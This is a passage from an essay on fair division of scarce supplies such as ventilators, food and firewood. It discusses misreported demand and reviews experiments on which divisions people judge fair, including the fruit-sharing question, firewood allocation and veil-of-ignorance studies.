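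Manshadi and colleagues, who proposed the policy, acknowledge that proportional allocation can reward overstated demand but assume that claimants can't misreport. They argue that need is verifiable in a pandemic or natural disaster and that the US Disaster Fraud Act allows severe punishment for false reports. They cite a lawsuit that accused New York City of fraudulently obtaining federal funds and led to a proposed $5.3 million settlement in 2019. The case shows that the government pursues false claims, but also that a large city may be willing to make them, and a settlement paid afterward doesn't help a hospital that went without ventilators.

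Their argument works best for needs that someone can count at the time of the request, such as the number of patients in intensive care. It is weaker for forecasts, which states have to use to get equipment before the patients arrive. Suppose two states face the same epidemic, and credible models predict that each will need between 500 and 2,000 ventilators. One asks for 1,000 and the other for 2,000. Under equal fractions the second state gets twice as many, and no prosecutor could show that it lied. The official could prevent this by using one model for every state, as FEMA may have done when it based its first formula on estimated needs.

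The argument hardly applies to food banks, which Manshadi and colleagues also mention as a use for their policy. A pantry that makes a routine request for 100 boxes isn't claiming a disaster, and the driver can't check how many people will come that afternoon. A food bank could compare each pantry's requests with the visitor numbers the pantry reports over several months, but a pantry that wanted more food could inflate those numbers too.

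## What divisions do people judge fair?

Even an official who can verify every need has to defend the division to the people who go short. Since the late 1970s, researchers have studied which divisions people judge fair. Some asked volunteers to divide a good between two strangers, and others had groups choose a rule before any member knew how it would affect them.

### Grapefruit and avocados

For *On Dividing Justly* (1984), Yaari and Bar-Hillel added a question about fruit to the Hebrew University's entrance examination. Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of vitamin F from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. Both care only about getting as much of the vitamin as possible, and they can't trade afterwards. Applicants had five minutes to pick the most just of five divisions or write in their own.

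Maximin gives Smith all the avocados, because they are useless to Jones. If Jones gets $g$ grapefruit, the two men get the same amount of vitamin when

$$100g = 50(12-g) + 50\times 12.$$

Jones gets 8 grapefruit, Smith gets the other 4 and all the avocados, and each obtains 800 milligrams. Any other division leaves one of them with less. Of 163 respondents, 82 percent chose this division. Only 2 percent chose the division with the greatest total, in which Jones gets all the grapefruit and obtains 1,200 milligrams, while Smith gets all the avocados and obtains 600.

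Other applicants answered versions in which Smith's body used the fruit less well. In two further versions the men had the same needs but different tastes. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detested avocados, while Smith liked both equally but would pay less.

| Difference between the men | Jones's figure | Smith's figure | Grapefruit for Jones under maximin | Chose maximin | Chose greatest total |
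|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin per fruit | 100 mg | 50 mg | 8 | 82% | 2% |
| Vitamin per fruit | 100 mg | 20 mg | 4 | 82% | 3% |
| Vitamin per fruit | 100 mg | 9.1 mg | 2 | 38% | 12% |
| Price they would pay | 100 cents | 50 cents | 8 | 28% | 35% |
| Price they would pay | 100 cents | 20 cents | 4 | 6% | 47% |

When Smith's yield fell to 20 milligrams, Jones got 4 fewer grapefruit under maximin, though his own needs hadn't changed, and support stayed at 82 percent. At 9.1 milligrams, Jones got only 2 grapefruit under maximin. Maximin was still the most common answer, but most respondents chose something else, including 27 percent who split the grapefruit equally and gave Smith all the avocados. So people gave priority to the worse-off man but put some limit on how much the other had to give up, as Arrow thought they should.

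The taste versions have the same mathematics as the vitamin ones, so a rule based only on the numbers must give the same answer to both. But respondents answered them differently, and very few would give Smith extra fruit because he enjoyed it less.

The version with 20 milligrams also tests the rule that gives everyone the same fraction of what they could have had alone, which gave more to the near village and less to the distant one. Jones could get 1,200 milligrams alone and Smith 480. Under this rule each gets two thirds of that, so Jones gets 800 milligrams with 8 grapefruit and Smith gets 320 with 4. Only 7 percent chose that division. Most respondents thought Smith should get as much vitamin as Jones, even though Smith needed more fruit to get it.

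These answers are about vitamins obtained, not fill rates, because neither man has a fixed demand and each wants as much as he can get. If both needed 1,000 milligrams, the popular division would also equalise fill rates, at 80 percent. But if Jones needed 800 milligrams and Smith 1,600, equal fill rates of 60 percent would give them 480 and 960, and the study doesn't show whether respondents would have preferred that to 800 each. It supports dividing by assessed need when everyone has to reach the same standard. It doesn't support dividing by request, and the answers about tastes are evidence against it.

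People also seem to look at the goods themselves. In another version, Jones needs vitamin F from grapefruit but can absorb it only with some vitamin G from avocados, and Smith needs only vitamin G. The two men can reach the same pairs of vitamin amounts as in the original question. But only 37 percent of 110 respondents chose 800 milligrams each, and 38 percent chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. The second division splits the avocados equally, which probably looked fair because avocados were the only fruit that both men could use.

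### Firewood and unequal needs

In *Equal Deeds, Different Needs*, Bauer and Romann specified how much each recipient needed. In their story, two people who can't afford heating each cut 500 logs in the community forest, but one needs more wood than the other. A sample of 400 people, chosen to resemble the German population, divided the 1,000 logs in 20 cases. The two people's combined need was 2,000 logs in half of the cases and 500 in the other half.

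Respondents could choose any division. The table shows how many logs the needier person would get under three simple rules when there isn't enough wood.

| Logs needed by each | Equal split | Equal-awards rule | Equal fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 and 200 | 500 | 800 | 900 |
| 1,600 and 400 | 500 | 600 | 800 |
| 1,400 and 600 | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| 1,200 and 800 | 500 | 500 | 600 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
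| Average | 500 | 580 | 700 |

In these cases respondents gave the needier person about 565 logs on average, which is more than an equal split and far less than equal fractions would give. The average is close to what the equal-awards rule gives, but it's possible that nobody followed that rule. If 65 percent of people had split the wood equally and 35 percent had used equal fractions, the average would have been 570. Both people had also done the same work, which gave respondents a reason to favour equal amounts that wouldn't apply to a vaccine shipment.

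Scarcity made respondents less generous to the needier person. When there was twice as much wood as anyone needed, that person got about 600 logs, although an equal split would have covered both needs. Blame also affected the division. The needier person needed a warmer room because of a disease, which in half of the cases came from heavy smoking against a doctor's advice and in the other half was present from birth. The smoker got less wood than the person born with the disease, but still more than the 500 logs they had cut. Bauer, Meyer and colleagues (2020) had already found the same pattern with 200 people in *Need, Equity, and Accountability*.

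The kind of need made no significant difference. The needier person's average share was between 58 and 59 percent whether the two people needed the wood to survive, to live decently, to take part in social life or to heat an art studio. Bauer and Romann suspect that they didn't make the differences between these needs noticeable enough. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, a 2023 study did find a ranking, with survival first, then decency, belonging and autonomy.

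### When the dividers are also the claimants

Respondents who divide other people's firewood lose nothing by being generous, but in *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) had groups of three bargain over 24 points that were worth money to them. Each player had a threshold, the number of points they needed to enter a second stage and earn more. One player could make a deal with either of the other two, and that deal fixed all three shares. In 13 of the 14 set-ups, the points were enough to meet everyone's threshold.

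Groups often failed to meet all three players' needs. When the player in the middle needed 5 points and the others needed 1 each, 78 percent of groups met all three needs. When the needs were 5, 9 and 9, which add up to 23, only 28 percent did. When one outer player needed 12 points and the other needed 1, the player who needed 12 received 7.7 on average, less than a third more than the other's 6.0.

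Groups met a need much less often once it exceeded 8 points, an equal share of the 24. People were willing to give up money to meet someone else's need, but much less willing if that person would end up with more than they had. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger found in *More Satisfaction, Less Equality* (2024) that making needs visible led to more need satisfaction and less equality.

Unlike the fill rate, the measure Kittel and colleagues use counts only whether each person reaches their threshold, so a player who gets 11 of the 12 points they need scores the same as one who gets none. By this measure, serving the three clinics in order of arrival is better than giving them equal fractions.

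People may judge fairness more by whether someone's supply reaches a threshold than by the fill rate. In *Needs as reference points*, Weiss, Bauer and Traub (2017) asked people to judge cases in which only the state could meet someone's need for housing. They concluded that marginal gains to the poor don't affect these judgements while the need is far from met. If so, few people would think a division fairer because it raised the lowest fill rate from 10 to 15 percent, although maximin would give up a great deal of other people's supply to do so.

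Philosophers and economists in the same German research group have tried to build a better measure. Siebel (2017), in *To Each According to His Needs*, found that hardly anyone had considered how to measure need-based justice, although the idea is an old one. Traub, Bauer and colleagues (2017) proposed a measure in *On the Measurement of Need-based Justice*. Springhorn (2024), in *On the Measurement of Need-based Justice II*, treats the step from one person to a group as a separate problem. He lists conditions for a group measure and offers one that meets them.

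At that step, the minimum, the average and the number of people fully served give different results, as they did for the three clinics. Bauer (2018), in *Sated but Thirsty*, adds that a measure that covers only one kind of need isn't enough. Someone with all the food they need and no water has an average fill rate of one half, which badly misdescribes their situation.

### Choosing a rule behind a veil

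Another group of experiments imitates the choice behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe 81 groups of students in Florida, Maryland, Manitoba and Poland, in a project whose first results they published with Cheryl Eavey in 1987. Each group discussed four principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one:

- make the lowest income as high as possible, which is maximin
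- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible while nobody falls below a floor
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes

In most of the experiments, a random draw then put each student in an income class, and the money they took home depended on that class.

The groups usually agreed, and 78 percent chose a floor. Hardly any chose maximin. In one comparison under matching conditions, all 14 North American groups and 9 of the 12 Polish groups chose a floor, while the other three Polish groups chose the highest average or a limit on the gap. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa, who ran the Polish experiments, also asked the students for their individual rankings (*Principles of Distributive Justice*, 1991). The floor ranked first and maximin last.

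The students gave fairly ordinary reasons. One said, "I would like to see that everyone at least has the basic things", and added that after that they didn't really care. Others worried that a high floor would discourage work. Frohlich and Oppenheimer compare this reasoning to a remark by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought Rawls's arguments for maximin justified only insurance against disaster. People insure their houses against fire, but they don't give up everything else to make the worst case as good as possible.

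This is strong evidence about how students would like to distribute income, but it doesn't transfer easily to rationing. The main objection to maximin in these discussions was that it would weaken the incentive to work and so lower the average. Dividing a fixed stock of doses differently has no such effect. If each dose treats one patient, every division has the same average, so maximizing the average with a floor permits any division that meets the floor. The groups also agreed more on the type of rule than on the level of the floor, which averaged between $10,000 and $11,300 a year in the three North American locations and almost $20,000 in Poland.

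Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, argue that such experiments never tested Rawls properly, because a little cash doesn't matter to people's lives the way his primary goods do. They had students in Taiwan choose how to split money between two positions before learning which one they would occupy. The choices ran from 240 and 0 to 80 and 80, and each step took 20 from one position to give the other 10. Afterwards everyone did a paid task of moving sliders to an exact point on the screen. When the split had no effect on this task, 14 percent chose 80 and 80, about the same share as in an earlier German experiment. When anyone who received less than 75 had to work without the numerical scale that made the task easy, 54 percent chose 80 and 80.

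That fits Rawls's condition that some outcomes are intolerable, but it also fits Harsanyi's averaging. In the second version, 80 and 80 gives a student 40 fewer units on average than 240 and 0. Students completed about 7.7 more tasks with the scale than without it, at 30 units each, so an even chance of losing the scale meant an expected loss of about 115 units. Two thirds of those who chose the equal split were also maximising their own expected utility. Teng and colleagues then lowered the threshold to 35, which both people could reach with 160 and 40. In that version, expected utility predicted the choices but a preference for maximin didn't, so the students behaved more like people who want a floor.

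Survey experiments described in *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* found more support for maximin among ordinary people. Their reasons, which included fear of loss and their sense of their own luck, were neither Rawls's nor Harsanyi's.

### Attention to the worst position

People may care about the lowest position without choosing the rule that maximises it. In a 2016 experiment that *Economics of the community mechanism* summarises, Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues asked people to divide payments among three others and to choose lotteries for themselves. Those who picked the division with the highest minimum also tended to pick the lottery with the highest minimum, and those who wanted the largest total for others took bigger gambles. But whatever they chose, participants tended to look for the lowest payment in both tasks.

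Ueshima and Kameda (2021), in *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, asked whether people who reject unequal divisions dislike the gap or are concerned about the person at the bottom. They gave 36 Tokyo students 48 choices between two ways of dividing money among three strangers. One option had a higher total, and the other had a higher minimum and less inequality. The students chose the option with the higher minimum 73 percent of the time. The difference in the minimum predicted their choices better than the difference in inequality did. It also better predicted the path of the computer mouse, starting about half a second after the figures appeared.

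The display may have contributed to this result, because it gave the minimum in yen but inequality as a Gini coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that few people use. Still, the result suggests that most of these students wouldn't have approved of the pantry that left 68 pounds of food on the shelf to keep fill rates equal.

The preference is weaker when people divide harm. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (2026), 68 people chose between a large harm to one person and smaller harms, greater in total, to each member of a group. They spread the harm over the group in 59 percent of cases.

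### Can a survey show which rule is right?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer blame the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls on the method both used, because one philosopher can't work out alone what people with different lives would agree on after an argument. So they asked groups of students to discuss and agree on a rule. They think the groups' choices can have ethical weight, but only if the conditions made people reason impartially, so popularity alone doesn't make a rule right. To test for impartiality, they checked whether the students were varied, whether their backgrounds explained the results, and whether the groups' choices reflected what the members wanted. Polish and North American students differed in their attitudes to risk, luck and minorities, but most groups in both places chose a rule with a guaranteed minimum.

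But the students still knew who they were, and one said in the discussion that they planned to make a lot of money after fifty. The more serious problem is that a choice behind a veil is also a gamble. Kameda's results suggest that people who like risk choose different divisions from people who don't, so such an experiment may partly measure taste for risk. This adds to Otsuka's objection that the veil treats a conflict between two people as a choice for one. The Jones and Smith case avoids this problem because the respondent is neither of them and has to compare the complaints each could make. The fruit and firewood cases are therefore better evidence about rationing than choices behind a veil.

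Yaari and Bar-Hillel defended the use of such judgements with Rawls's own method, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. They argued that a theory of justice is in doubt if it conflicts with what disinterested people think after reflection. They accepted that at some point the judgements might have to be revised to fit the theory, but thought the subject was still far from that point. Their only general conclusion was that a satisfactory theory would need a lot of detail and that no sweeping formula was likely to be enough.

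A sceptic could object that five minutes in an entrance examination doesn't count as reflection. Yaari and Bar-Hillel admit that the setting may have made applicants look for a correct answer, and two equal numbers look correct. But they got similar answers from lecture audiences and economists. There is no evidence that people would divide real fruit this way, though Yaari and Bar-Hillel argue that what people judge fair is more relevant to justice than what they do.

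The deeper objection is that a large majority can be wrong. Frohlich and Oppenheimer take the wide agreement that certain historical abuses were unfair as evidence of a shared moral sense, but those abuses often had plenty of support at the time. Agreement is better evidence when people can give a reason for their answer that survives criticism. The distinction between needs and tastes meets that standard fairly well, since Dworkin had independent arguments against compensating people for expensive tastes.

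The smoker's smaller share of firewood is harder to defend. The respondents knew that the smoker had ignored a doctor's advice, but a hospital that copied them would have to investigate how each patient became ill, and would sometimes get it wrong. It would also have to decide whether skiing, overwork or a poor diet counts as a fault. Someone who agrees that people should bear the consequences of their own choices could still object to doctors making these judgments.
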